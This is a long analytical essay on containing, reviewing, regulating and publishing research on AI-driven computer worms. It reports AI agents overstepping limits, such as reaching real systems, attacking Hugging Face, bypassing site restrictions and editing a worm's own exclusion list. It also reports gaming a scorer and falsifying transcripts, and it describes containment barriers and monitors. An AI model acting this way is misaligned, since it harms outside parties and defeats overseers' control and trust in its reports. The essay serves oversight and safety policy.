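A ban based on the kind of result makes less sense for software than for pathogens. The U.S. Government policy covers research that makes a pathogen more transmissible, but every worm is transmissible, including a harmless one that researchers use to test a filter. The pause on tuberculosis work shows that a broad category can do harm even in biology. Reviewing worms according to what they could do outside the test network would be better. The policy's threshold could help with this, because it treats research as potentially dangerous only if experts would expect a dangerous outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", not if they merely consider one possible. A reviewer could ask whether experts would expect the worm to spread on ordinary systems.

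Funding rules would also achieve less for AI worms. A virologist needs an expensive laboratory and usually a grant, so a government can stop much dangerous work by refusing to fund it. The Toronto worm uses a model that anyone can download and that fits on one graphics processor.

Several other rules for virus research also suit worm research. The US policy requires researchers to stop immediately if their work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, and to notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Worm researchers should have a similar rule, because a program driven by a model can do things they did not plan. When the Toronto worm removed addresses from the list of machines it was supposed to leave alone, this rule would have required the team to stop the run and reassess the risk before continuing.

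Lipsitch and Inglesby want people with no personal stake in the outcome to direct the risk assessment. In their own dispute with Fouchier, neither side was well placed to settle the matter, because he was estimating the danger of his own work and they were campaigning for a moratorium. Independence matters at least as much for worms, since there is so little data with which to correct a biased guess.

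Researchers should also decide what they could responsibly publish before they build anything. After the ferret dispute, the US health department decided to fund gain-of-function studies only if it expected the researchers to publish them. That rule can't be copied exactly, because a worm study may be worth doing even if its code stays private. But a team that can't describe a useful and safe publication in advance should reconsider the experiment, since the 2011 advisory board had to debate what to do with viruses that already existed.

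## Keeping an experimental worm inside the laboratory

Containment means the technical and human measures that keep an experimental worm inside its test network. A laboratory has to prevent the worm from spreading out, outsiders from stealing it, and its own staff from running it in the wrong place. Even perfect isolation of the test network can't prevent someone from stealing the source code from the laptops where researchers wrote it, or from starting the worm by mistake on a computer connected to the university's network.

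### A barrier the worm cannot change

The University of Toronto describes the laboratory that held the Toronto worm as "walled off from the outside world". A hypervisor, the software that creates and controls FakeCorp's virtual machines, runs on the real computer underneath, where a program inside a virtual machine normally can't touch it. The team put all its main barriers there, outside the virtual machines. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* states that "containment enforcement must reside in a privilege domain the agent cannot reach".

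Writing limits into the worm, or installing protective software on the machines it was going to attack, would have been easier but unreliable, because the worm is designed to take control of those machines and can then change anything on them, including itself. The team saw it alter its own code on several occasions after it failed to enter a machine or copy itself. Morris's limiter failed in 1988 even though his worm could not rewrite it.

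The Toronto team also built some limits into the worm. These limits do no harm, but a reviewer should give them very little weight.

Four layers of protection enforce the rule. The first blocks all traffic leaving the virtual machines unless the team has specifically allowed it. The second is a stand-in for the internet that lets the worm download only copies of ordinary software that the team saved beforehand. The third isolates the laboratory's servers in case traffic gets out through them some other way. The fourth is a cryptographic check meant to prevent anyone from accidentally running the worm outside the test network. Automatic monitors continuously inspect these barriers and restore any setting that changes.

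The stand-in shows that containment can make an experiment less realistic. The team had to guess in advance what the worm would try to download, whereas a real worm would have access to the whole internet. Some of the worm's failures may therefore have been due to a missing file. This seems a minor drawback, especially as the error makes the worm look weaker than it is, and readers can allow for it.

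Three of the layers guard against the worm spreading outside the laboratory, and the cryptographic check guards against staff mistakes, but none of them offers much protection against theft. To reduce that risk, the team restricted the source code, settings and experimental data to its own members, under the university's oversight, and asked university officials to help defend its equipment against intruders.

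The team reports that its precautions kept the worm inside the laboratory, but says future experiments will need more layers of protection because models are improving and criminals are likely to take more interest. The four existing layers may also share a weakness, since the same team set them all up.

### Test environments that leaked in 2026

In 2026, several well-funded organisations learned that their test environments were less sealed than they had thought, or that leaving them open was a mistake. All were running AI agents that could act on other computers, though none was testing a worm.

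In July, OpenAI ran a large test of hacking skills with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

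Many of the agents on the message board had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The investigators warn that they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis, and that their data missed a small part of the activity. The counts may therefore be inaccurate, but OpenAI had already disclosed the attack itself.

The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Fortune (2026) reports that it reviewed 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which Claude had done so and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes these incidents to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. OpenAI's models, by contrast, had used a previously unknown flaw to get out of a sealed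 environment.

Anthropic's first review also missed a fourth incident, from January, which the company found only in August while collecting records for METR, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. In all four cases, the instructions falsely told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access.

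The UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access, as it usually did for such tests at the time. In 9 of the 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows internet access by default.

Another set of cases came in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude getting around restrictions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies, and submitting a form it should not have submitted. The company says these cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the earlier ones. They were still unpleasant for the people affected. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно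 контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, mentions a false report of a killing sent to the Philadelphia police.

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. Сизов adds that the suspension will last until the company is confident that it can control its agents. At the end of August, Anthropic had already made "no internet" the default for tests of hacking skills. It extended the rule to all internal evaluations after the October cases, which involved agents looking things up online, a task that sounds harmless. Anyone deciding how tightly to seal an experiment should therefore consider what the agent could reach and do, rather than rely on the name of the test.

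Only OpenAI's agents broke out of a sealed environment. In the other cases, people had left a connection open, by mistake or on purpose. A team that puts all its effort into making its environment harder to break out of may be neglecting the more likely failure, which is that someone has left a connection open.

### How a worm experiment differs

A worm is more dangerous than these agents in one respect, because its makers designed it to spread. Nobody had built the agents to do that, and even with internet access, Claude went beyond its limits in only about one in five of the institute's runs. A worm with an open connection would try to escape in nearly every run, although it would succeed only if it found a machine it could enter.

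An escaped worm would also be harder to stop. METR describes the attack on Hugging Face as winding down after many of the agents' runs ended. Those agents ran on OpenAI's systems and depended on OpenAI's models, so the company could shut them off. An escaped copy of the Toronto worm might keep using a model on somebody else's machine, where its makers couldn't shut it off.

A worm that runs on a downloaded model is easier to seal in. A test of a commercial model needs at least one outside connection so that the agent can reach the company's model. The Toronto worm used a downloaded model on the laboratory's own hardware, so it needed no outside connection. But if such a worm escapes, nobody can withdraw the model. I would still choose the complete seal, though more then depends on the seal holding.

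Worm experiments are also few enough to check by hand. A team that plans 15 week-long runs can easily have someone inspect the connections before each one. This would be very slow for AI companies' hacking tests, which they run many thousands of times.

### How small risks add up

Suppose each run of a worm has an independent 0.1% chance of letting it escape. The chance of at least one escape in *n* runs is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ. For 15 runs, as in the Toronto experiment, that is 1.5%, which a university might accept. If 100 teams each do 15 runs, the chance of at least one escape among them is 78%.

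The 0.1% is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real figure. To keep the total risk from those 1,500 runs below 1%, the risk per run would have to be under about 1 in 150,000. Unpublished runs count too, because a worm can escape just as easily from a practice run or from one that the team later excludes. At 0.1% per run, a team that did five practice runs for every published one would have 90 runs in all and an 8.6% risk of an escape.

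An escape might not cause a serious outbreak. If one escape in 20 did, the chance of at least one such outbreak across all 1,500 runs would be about 7%.

Anthropic's review provides a real number to compare with these invented ones, but it is hard to use. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 1 in 47,000, far below 0.1%. At that rate, 1,500 runs would carry a total risk of about 3%. But four incidents in 481 million records is about 1 in 120 million, and that rate is lower only because Anthropic widened its search to include many records of work that was never likely to cause trouble. A laboratory can therefore make its record look safer by counting more low-risk work.

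The four incidents also had a common source, since the same partner had built all the tests concerned. This suggests that the assumption of independent runs is wrong. If a team has connected its network incorrectly, every run is exposed, and if it has connected it properly, perhaps none is. It matters a good deal where the 0.1% comes from:

| Source of the 0.1% risk | Chance of any escape: one team, 15 runs | Chance of any escape: 100 teams, 15 runs each |
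|---|---|---|
| Separate bad luck in each run | 1.5% | 78% |
| A mistake in a team's network, which exposes all its runs | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| A mistake in one design that every team uses | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The average number of runs from which a worm escapes is 1.5 in all three cases with 100 teams, even though the bottom row looks by far the safest. When every team uses the same design, escapes are very unlikely, but if they happen, worms get out of every laboratory. Sharing Toronto's test network, as the team plans, should prevent many beginners' mistakes, and it makes a thorough check of that one design unusually valuable.

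Each team may honestly report a 1.5% risk that its worm will escape, while people outside the laboratories face a 78% risk from all the teams combined. The containment standard should therefore cover the whole field and be stricter than any one team would choose for itself.

### What a minimum standard should require

The Toronto team recommends that experts review the containment of such experiments separately from the science, with minimum requirements for isolation, monitoring and a means of stopping the worm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out more detailed rules for outside organisations that test the company's unreleased models with reduced safeguards. In it, the company admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. The rules are for ordinary hacking tests, but most also suit worm experiments.

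**Independent review** is worth having, whoever carries it out, because a team that has spent months on its network is badly placed to notice what it has overlooked. The review has to happen before the first run, so academic peer review would usually be too late. The Toronto paper was still under peer review when the team published it, after the worm had finished running. Reviewing a written plan is also insufficient. Anyone who read the plan for the tests behind Anthropic's four incidents would have wrongly concluded that there was no internet connection. Anthropic now wants its partners to verify the actual settings before every evaluation, and for a worm I would treat this as more important than reviewing the plan.

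Anthropic next asks partners to test the environment in stages before starting a set of runs. The model first examines the settings for weaknesses, then tries to get out. It has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds, and people supervise closely. The environment has no internet connection, and ideally a second sealed environment surrounds it.

A worm team could first test its containment using the same model without the software for copying itself, then move to a chain of three machines, and only after that to a larger network. Before each stage, the team should decide what result would make it stop. Passing the early stages is only moderate evidence of safety, because a model that fails to find a way out in one attempt may find one in another. Failing them is strong evidence that the containment is inadequate, and discovering this early does little harm compared with discovering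 it later.

**Monitoring** has to happen during the run. Before July, Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live but generally had software review a sample of the records afterwards, and the January incident went unnoticed until August. The Toronto worm spread slowly enough for somebody watching it live to act, but a review seven months later would have been too late. OpenAI's agents set up their main message board on the evening of 8 July and did not begin the attack until the 11th, so a monitor that ended the runs at the first unauthorised message would have stopped them more than two days before the attack.

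A monitor should be out of the worm's reach for the same reason the barrier should. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, although only on a small scale. The Toronto team's direct checks on its machines guarded against such falsification.

It is less clear what should happen when a monitor finds something wrong. Toronto's system automatically restores a barrier that has changed. Anthropic's new software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. For a worm, ending the run seems right even if the barrier has been restored, because a copy may have left before then. False alarms would waste little work. If the chance of a false alarm were 1% each day, a seven-day run would finish without one 93% of the time, and a team doing 15 runs would expect to repeat about one.

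**A means of stopping the worm** has to act on every machine at once from outside, by shutting down the virtual machines together. The Toronto worm has no central point that researchers can switch off, and surviving copies can reinfect cleaned machines. Stopping it by hand is unreliable, as the Toronto team found when it missed a copy. Researchers should test the shutdown before they need it.

Researchers should also end a run once they have little left to learn from it. At that point, a worm that has taken over all the easy machines and keeps failing on the rest may be at its least predictable. Anthropic warns that agents with an impossible task tend to look for other ways to complete it, and the agents in OpenAI's test did so. The Toronto worm changed its own code after failed attempts.

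Leaving out concealment is mainly a precaution against misuse, but it also helps with containment. The Toronto team missed a copy of its worm even though the worm wasn't designed to hide. The team left out hiding features that were "not strictly necessary to demonstrate the credibility of the threat". That standard is sensible but rather loose, since a later team could say that its question requires such features. Researchers who want to test whether defenders can detect a hidden program could use one that hides but can't copy itself. I find it hard to think of a question that would justify building a program that does both.

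**Destruction or secure storage** deals with the risk that remains after the experiment ends. The risk of theft depends on how many copies exist and for how long, not on the number of runs. If each stored copy had a 0.5% chance of being stolen each year, the chance of at least one theft would be 14% for three copies kept for ten years, but 0.5% for one copy deleted after a year. Deleting everything would be safest, but then nobody could check the result or test a defence against the original worm. A reasonable compromise is to destroy the infected machines and all spare copies immediately, keep one copy of the code offline, and set a date by which the team must delete it or explain why it still needs it.

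I think laboratories also have a duty to tell each other about accidents. Anthropic discovered its incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the environment Anthropic's partner had built might have stayed connected much longer.

### Who could afford to meet it

Strict standards might limit this research to wealthy institutions. The Toronto team had to build its own test network because it found no existing one that was secure, realistic and fast enough. It calls creating a safe laboratory "a significant endeavour". The team also had 30 graphics processors, more than many university groups have. Companies can commit far more resources. In 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, which is more people than most computer science departments employ.

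A rule that only AI companies could meet would exclude university researchers, who have built several of the worms we have learned the most from, including AgentWorm. The public would then have to rely on the companies for evidence about their own systems, and the companies have an interest in how dangerous those systems appear.

But the events of 2026 don't suggest that money keeps an experiment contained. Tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the richest organisations in the field, reached other people's computers. In Anthropic's case, checking one setting would have prevented this. The Toronto team spent much less and reports no escape, although 15 published runs can't show that its network was safer.

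Many of the requirements are also cheap because they take time and discipline but little equipment. These include checking the connections before each run, writing down when to stop the experiment, leaving out features that hide the worm, and deleting spare copies. The main expenses are building the network and keeping people available for weeks to respond to alarms. Published designs like Toronto's would reduce the cost of building the network, and a public laboratory shared by several universities could reduce both costs.

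The standard can also vary with the danger. A message like AgentWorm does not need the same precautions as malware that works out its own attacks. But every team should have to meet the standard for the experiment it wants to do, however little money it has. A team's budget doesn't change the risk that an escaped worm poses to people outside the laboratory, and they have not agreed to accept more risk so that the team can do its research.

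A group without the resources to contain 33 machines for a week can run a smaller experiment. Three virtual machines and a small model might fit on one server, which the group could isolate by unplugging its network cable.

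## Who may authorise and review such an experiment

A group that disconnects its server from the network and runs a worm on its own three virtual machines probably breaks no law and needs nobody's permission. It is harder to say whether it should need permission, and from whom. The rules followed by people who already attack computers with the owners' consent are a sensible place to start.

Red teaming means attacking a system at its owner's request to find weaknesses. It depends on four norms. The owner authorises the test in writing. The owner and the testers agree on a scope, which defines which systems the testers may attack, how and when. The testers stop if they damage something, go outside the scope or find a real intruder. Afterwards they report everything they found and did, so that the owner can repair the flaws and undo any changes.

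Governments now organise such tests too. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre launched a scheme of simulated attacks for the country's most critical organisations (Whitehouse, 2026, *CTO at NCSC Summary*).

### Permission for something that picks its own targets

All four norms rely on a person choosing each target. But a worm's scope depends on where it spreads, which its makers find out afterwards.

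Suppose a company orders a test on a network of 1,000 connected machines, ten of which are suppliers' machines or employees' own laptops. A tester who attacks 20 machines can check who owns each one first. A worm that reached 62% of the network, as Toronto's did, would on average enter about six of those ten without their owners' consent.

Giving the worm a list of forbidden machines does not reliably keep it off them, since the Toronto worm removed addresses from such a list. The duty to stop is also harder to meet because the testers must stop every copy, and the Toronto team missed one. If they don't know where every copy went, they also can't give the owner a complete report.

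Permission for a worm therefore has to cover a sealed network and everything in it, rather than a list of targets. A laboratory can arrange this easily because it owns all the machines, but it is then giving permission to itself. In ordinary red teaming, the owner's consent largely justifies the test because the owner bears most of the risk. In a worm experiment, the people who most need protection are outside the network, and the owner's consent does not protect them.

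*The Menlo Report* (2012), a set of ethical guidelines for computing research, suggests that a network's operator may sometimes consent for its customers when researchers can't realistically ask each of them. That might justify testing a worm inside one company's network, but the operator's consent wouldn't cover people on other networks if the worm escaped. The best substitute for their consent is a reviewer who considers their interests and has the power to refuse the experiment.

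### What ethics boards look for

University ethics boards can stop a study before it begins, but their main job is to protect the people whom researchers study. US rules define a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains either data, by intervening or interacting with them, or identifiable private information. FakeCorp's 33 virtual machines had no real users, so a board applying this definition could correctly conclude that it had nothing to review.

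The definition can also draw a board's attention to the wrong part of an experiment. A board reviewing Morris II might have asked about the archived Enron emails because real people wrote them, although the emails have been public for years. It would have had no particular reason to ask whether the worm could escape the test environment.

David Dittrich and Erin Kenneally led the working group that wrote *The Menlo Report* to address this problem, with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. The report keeps the three principles of the Belmont Report: respect for persons, beneficence (doing more good than harm) and justice. It adds respect for law and the public interest. Under this fourth principle, researchers should check the law, be open about their methods and results, and answer for what they do.

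For worm research, the most useful change in *The Menlo Report* is that reviewers first ask whether a study has "human-harming potential", rather than whether it involves human subjects. The report gives malware that controls compromised machines as an example. A working worm clearly meets that test, even when nobody takes part in the experiment.

Under the guidelines, researchers should also identify everyone with something at stake, including network owners and the malicious actors who might use the results. The ethics statement in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* lists the stakeholders as the research team, the public and the research community. It discusses criminals as a danger but treats the owners of vulnerable networks as part of the public. A hospital with old equipment has much more to lose from a worm than most people do, and a reviewer who had hospitals in mind might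 have asked different questions.

No one is obliged to follow these guidelines. The working group chose not to recommend a means of enforcement and hoped to make self-regulation more consistent. Its members Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey (2013) acknowledge in *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* that the pressure to publish, win tenure and deliver on grants can conflict with ethics, which can make self-regulation hard. A team that has spent a year on a worm faces these pressures when it decides whether to run it.

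### The Linux study that passed review

The best-known failure of review in this field involved an experiment on Linux, the open-source operating system that runs much of the internet. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether somebody could slip security flaws into Linux by offering repairs that looked helpful. In 2020 they sent a few flawed repairs to the people who maintain the kernel, the core of the system, without telling them it was an experiment. Wu and Lu say they stepped in before anyone adopted one.

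Wu and Lu did not consult the university's ethics board beforehand because they did not think they were doing research on people. The board later considered the study, agreed with them and granted an exemption. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the field's leading conferences, accepted the paper.

The maintainers objected because they had spent their time checking deliberately flawed code. In April 2021 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, banned contributions from the university. Linux developers then rechecked more than 400 earlier contributions from people there. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew their paper.

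The researchers and the board thought of the study as research on a process, even though the process consisted of people reading code and the researchers were deceiving them. Anyone following the norms of red teaming would have seen the problem immediately, since nobody in charge of Linux had authorised the test. Wu and Lu could have got permission without losing the element of surprise by asking one or two senior maintainers and not telling the rest, as red teams do when they test whether a company's staff will notice an attack.

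The reviewers overlooked the Linux maintainers, who were easy to identify, could find out what had happened, and had the power to respond. This is a discouraging precedent for the review of worm experiments, because nobody can say in advance who the victims of an escaped worm would be.

### Conferences see the work when it is finished

The Minnesota case led security conferences to take ethics more seriously. The IEEE symposium set up a research ethics committee. Financial Cryptography and Data Security 2027's *Ethics and Etiquette* requires authors to provide clear evidence that their work meets ethical standards, and the conference may reject papers that raise serious concerns.

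USENIX, a computing association that runs another of the leading security conferences, has changed its approach to research ethics more than once. For 2025, it asked researchers to consider everyone a study might affect, "not just the most obvious stakeholder". For 2026, it required every submission to include an ethics analysis on a dedicated page, according to *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025). The Toronto team says it followed the 2026 rules.

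In the preliminary call for papers for its 2027 conference, USENIX strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one. Reviewers must still assess the ethics of every paper, and they can ask for more information or reject a paper on ethical grounds. USENIX expects most papers to use established methods that need little ethical analysis, and wants to save the effort for research with new or substantial risks.

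Making the appendix optional is reasonable for the conference as a whole, since routine text about a harmless study protects nobody. But it lets authors decide whether their own work needs discussion. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* suggests that many papers handle ethics poorly because their authors are unaware of the implications. Wu and Lu would probably have seen no need for an appendix. A better rule would require one for any paper that reports self-spreading code, which reviewers can recognise without relying on the author's judgment, and keep it optional for other papers.

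A bigger problem is that peer review, including USENIX's own, comes after the worm has run, although USENIX says researchers should address ethical questions before they begin. For the first round of the 2027 conference, authors had to submit by 25 August 2026 and were due to hear the result 100 days later, on 3 December.

Rejection doesn't keep the paper from the public, because the rules allow authors to post it online during review. The threat of rejection may still make researchers more careful beforehand, especially students who need publications, but it has little effect on a company that can announce results on its own website.

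A conference could solve the timing problem by reviewing the plan instead of the paper. Some journals in psychology and medicine already assess a study's question and methods before the researchers collect any data, and agree to publish the results however they turn out. For worms, this would also give a team less reason to keep enlarging its experiment until the result is dramatic, because publication would already be guaranteed.

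### How Toronto handled it

The Toronto team did more than any current rule seems to have required. Before releasing the paper, it sought guidance through what it calls a university process "spanning appropriate offices". It told university officials how sensitive the experiments were, and disclosed the threat to several Canadian government bodies. The team says these conversations influenced how it contained the experiments, its review before publication and its plans for controlling access to the code.

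The university had to work out much of its review procedure as it went along. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* states that "new institutional processes had to be designed for research of this nature". If a large research university had no procedure ready for a worm, smaller ones probably don't either. The team would like the field to develop shared standards and recommends borrowing from how biologists review dual-use research.

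The ethics statement is less clear about who could have stopped the experiment. It describes guidance, awareness and disclosure, but mentions no decision by anyone outside the team to let the worm run. It does not name the university offices or government bodies involved. The researchers themselves judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. Nicolas Papernot initiated and supervised the project, coordinated the discussions with the university and the government about its risks, and wrote the ethics statement.

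Papernot was in effect presenting the case for his own project, and a reviewer who hears only from a project's leader depends on that person to notice the problems. None of this suggests bad faith. Papernot knew the work well, and the paper is unusually open about who did what.

The funding raises a similar question. The money came from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, and a grant by NSERC, Canada's research council for science and engineering. NSERC made the grant in partnership with ServiceNow, a software company that employs one of the paper's authors, and Defence Research and Development Canada, the defence ministry's research agency. The paper states that researchers funded in this way do not represent the agency or the government.

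A defence agency has good reason to pay for such research because it has networks to protect, but it may also be interested in the attack itself. Because the agency supported this experiment, it shouldn't count as an independent reviewer, though there is no evidence that it influenced the experiment, and its support doesn't make the results less reliable. The ethics statement doesn't name the government bodies consulted, so readers can't tell whether the agency was one of them.

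USENIX already has a workable definition of independence for its paper reviewers. A reviewer has a conflict of interest if they have shared an institution with an author in the past two years, have recently worked with the author, belong to an organisation that funds the author, or have a close personal relationship with the author. Under these rules, nobody from the University of Toronto, ServiceNow or the defence agency could have reviewed the worm paper. It would be odd to hold the people who decide whether to run a worm to a weaker standard.

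Besides being free of conflicts of interest, a reviewer needs to see the plan early enough to change it and be able to refuse it without suffering for it. A junior official in a university research office may have no financial interest in a worm and still find it very hard to say no to a well-known professor with a large grant.

A strict standard that excludes everyone with a connection could leave a panel that doesn't know what to ask, because few people understand both AI agents and containment, and many of them have worked together. One solution is to let experts with conflicts of interest give evidence to the panel but not vote.

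### What the law protects

There is more law on who gets punished than on who may approve an experiment. Since Morris's conviction, the main question for researchers has been whether good intentions protect them when they enter a computer without permission.

Researchers in the United States have some protection under a policy the Department of Justice announced in May 2022 (*Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*). It directed federal prosecutors, for the first time, not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. Their work must be designed to avoid any harm to people, and they must use what they learn primarily to make systems of that kind, or their users, safer. Somebody who finds flaws in order to extort the owners does not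 qualify, even if they call it research.

The policy only guides how prosecutors use their discretion. According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, researchers can't treat it as a firm assurance, and it doesn't affect civil claims under the same law, so an owner could still sue. The department has also archived the announcement, with a warning that the information may be outdated.

Researchers who run a worm on their own machines don't need this protection, because they don't enter any computer without permission. The case is harder if someone releases a worm to repair each machine it enters, like the white blood cells Jack Clark imagined. That person could truthfully say that the only purpose was to correct flaws, but would have more trouble with the requirement to avoid harm, given how badly Morris misjudged his own worm.

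A team whose worm escaped accidentally through a forgotten connection might avoid a criminal conviction, because the court in Morris's case required proof that he meant to enter computers without permission. The team could still face claims for damages, which the Justice Department's policy doesn't cover.

Britain is still debating whether to protect researchers. Critics of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 say that it makes ordinary security work a crime. In February 2026, members of Parliament proposed two reviews of the law, one on a legal defence for legitimate research (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). They withdrew the proposals after assurances from ministers (CyberUp Campaign, *Campaign mentioned as CMA Amendments withdrawn at Committee Stage from CSR Bill*). In May the government announced that it would reform the Act through a National Security Bill (Computer Weekly, *Computer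 Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) quotes the government's promise to "unlock the power of cyber security professionals".

The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports, citing people briefed on the plans, that the defence would cover only scanning, which means examining internet-connected systems from outside. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw, without confirming that it was real. They would also have to be British nationals with a particular accreditation, which about 300 people hold, or 0.4% of those working in the field. The government says it is still refining the proposal.

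The defence would also require researchers to carry out tests personally, and the government has not settled whether it would cover work by an AI agent. It would almost certainly not cover a worm, because a worm exploits the flaws it finds and nobody carries out each step in person. Excluding worms is right, even if the proposal is too narrow for other kinds of research, because no legal defence should cover a worm on strangers' computers.

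Reform also looks slow. Poireault (2026) reported in July, in *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders*, that one part of it, a new power to restrict people suspected of cybercrime, was due in late 2027 or early 2028. The most serious offence in the existing Act already covers unauthorised acts that recklessly cause or risk serious damage. Two young men had just been sentenced to five and a half years in prison each under that section for an attack on London's transport authority, only the second conviction of its kind. It is uncertain whether a careless laboratory could commit this offence, because running a worm on its own machines isn't an unauthorised act.

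The law in both countries therefore gives researchers a strong reason to work only on their own machines, but very little guidance on what they may do there.

### Three ways to approve a worm

At least three arrangements could fill this gap. Each university or company could have a local committee, a national body could license experiments, or funders and publishers could require approval before they fund or publish the work.

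| | Local committee | National licence | Funders and conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Probably weeks | Probably months | Funders decide before the work, conferences usually after it |
| Expertise | Knows the laboratory, but may never have seen a worm | Could employ specialists | Strong on security, weaker on checking a real network |
| Independence | Weak, because members share an employer with the team | Strong, unless the state wants the results | Fairly strong if members with conflicts step aside |
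| Reach | Its own staff and students | Companies and individuals, if the law includes them | Only people who want a grant or a publication |

Members of a local committee can visit the laboratory more easily than other reviewers can, and look for the kind of open connection behind most of the 2026 incidents at AI companies.

But local committees vary, and a bad experiment can go ahead if just one lenient committee approves it. Suppose ten universities each receive a proposal for the same ill-judged worm, and each committee has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that at least one approves it is about 65%. A single national body with the same error rate would have only a 10% chance of approving it.

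By the same arithmetic, a national body does worse when the proposal is good. If each committee has a 30% chance of wrongly refusing a valuable experiment, at least one of the ten will almost certainly allow it. A single national body would refuse it 30% of the time, and then nobody could run it. Central approval is therefore worth having when a wrong approval does much more harm than a wrong refusal. This is true of malware that works out its own attacks, but much less clearly true of a message like AgentWorm, which an existing setting can stop.

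A licensing system could easily repeat the flaw in Britain's proposed defence, which ties legal protection to a person's professional status. Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the British government, told The Record that this would "criminalise the individual, not the act". Licensing researchers would favour large firms, and a researcher's licence would be little evidence that a particular worm was safe. If governments do introduce licences, they should license the experiment rather than the researcher.

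A national body that is independent of the laboratory might still have close ties to government agencies that want new attacks for their own use, and it could be tempted to approve an experiment for that reason. It should therefore include people from outside government and publish the reasons for its decisions, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.

Funders are in a better position than conferences because they can refuse an experiment before anyone writes the code. Schmidt Sciences or NSERC could have required an outside review of the Toronto worm as a condition of the grant, without any new law. However, a grant often supports a broad programme, and researchers may think of the worm only after the money arrives, so the condition would have to apply to each new experiment.

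The most practical arrangement for universities combines the three. A local committee would inspect the network. A small outside panel without conflicts of interest would also have to approve any malware that works out its own attacks before its first run. Funders and conferences would refuse to support or publish any worm that lacked this approval. Several universities, or even several countries, could share the panel, which would need to meet only occasionally because few teams build worms. The arrangement could start with an agreement between a handful of funders and conferences, while a licence would have to wait for legislation.

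This arrangement would mostly not cover companies. Anthropic needed neither a grant nor a conference for its October worm, and a company that reviews its own experiments has the same conflict of interest as a university, usually with more money at stake. Some companies might use the outside panel voluntarily, since independent approval would be useful if the owners of damaged computers sued. An insurer could also insist on it. But a company that didn't want to risk a refusal could skip the review, so covering every company would require a law.

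Even a law would do little to stop individuals. Somebody at home with a downloaded model and one powerful graphics processor can build a worm without anyone knowing. A licence requirement would let the police act if they found the worm before its release, which may be useful. But if the requirement covered every program that copies itself, it would apply to a student who runs a copy of the 1988 worm on an old machine to see how it worked. To avoid this, the law would have to cover only worms that could plausibly spread on computers people use today.

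## What to publish and who may have the code

Someone who wants to build an AI worm at home needs a model, a powerful processor and the knowledge to make them work together. Anyone can download the model and buy the processor, so researchers can influence only the knowledge, by choosing what they publish and who may have their code.

### What a publication gives away

Uplift is the ability an attacker gains from a publication beyond what was already available. It depends on the reader as well as the paper. An intelligence agency with its own AI specialists may gain nothing from a paper that saves a small criminal gang a year of work. Uplift also shrinks over time, as models improve and other people publish similar results.

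A paper about a working worm can reveal that the attack is possible, roughly what kind of system carries it out, and the worm's code.

Knowing that an attack is possible can be enough to make someone try to build it. Suppose a worm would cost a gang $400,000 to develop and earn it $1 million if it worked. If the gang puts its chance of success at 20%, the expected return is $200,000, which is less than the development cost. If a demonstration raises that estimate to 70%, the expected return rises to $700,000. The gang still doesn't know how to build the worm, but it now has a reason to try. Researchers can't withhold the fact that the attack is possible, because that is the warning they want to give.

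Attackers can learn where to put their effort from a rough description of the system. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan and colleagues argue that small models did badly in earlier tests mainly because of the software around them. People who test models for safety need to know this, since they may be underestimating the models, but criminals can read it too.

Working code is the part of the research that helps attackers most, because it saves them months of trial and error and can be used by people who could never have written it. It is also the easiest part to leave out. A company deciding whether to divide up its network needs to know how far the worm spread and against what defences, but doesn't need the code.

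### Would attackers get there anyway?

People who publish attacks often argue that criminals would develop them anyway, so secrecy only keeps defenders ignorant. CleverHans Lab, for example, says that similar research is probably under way elsewhere.

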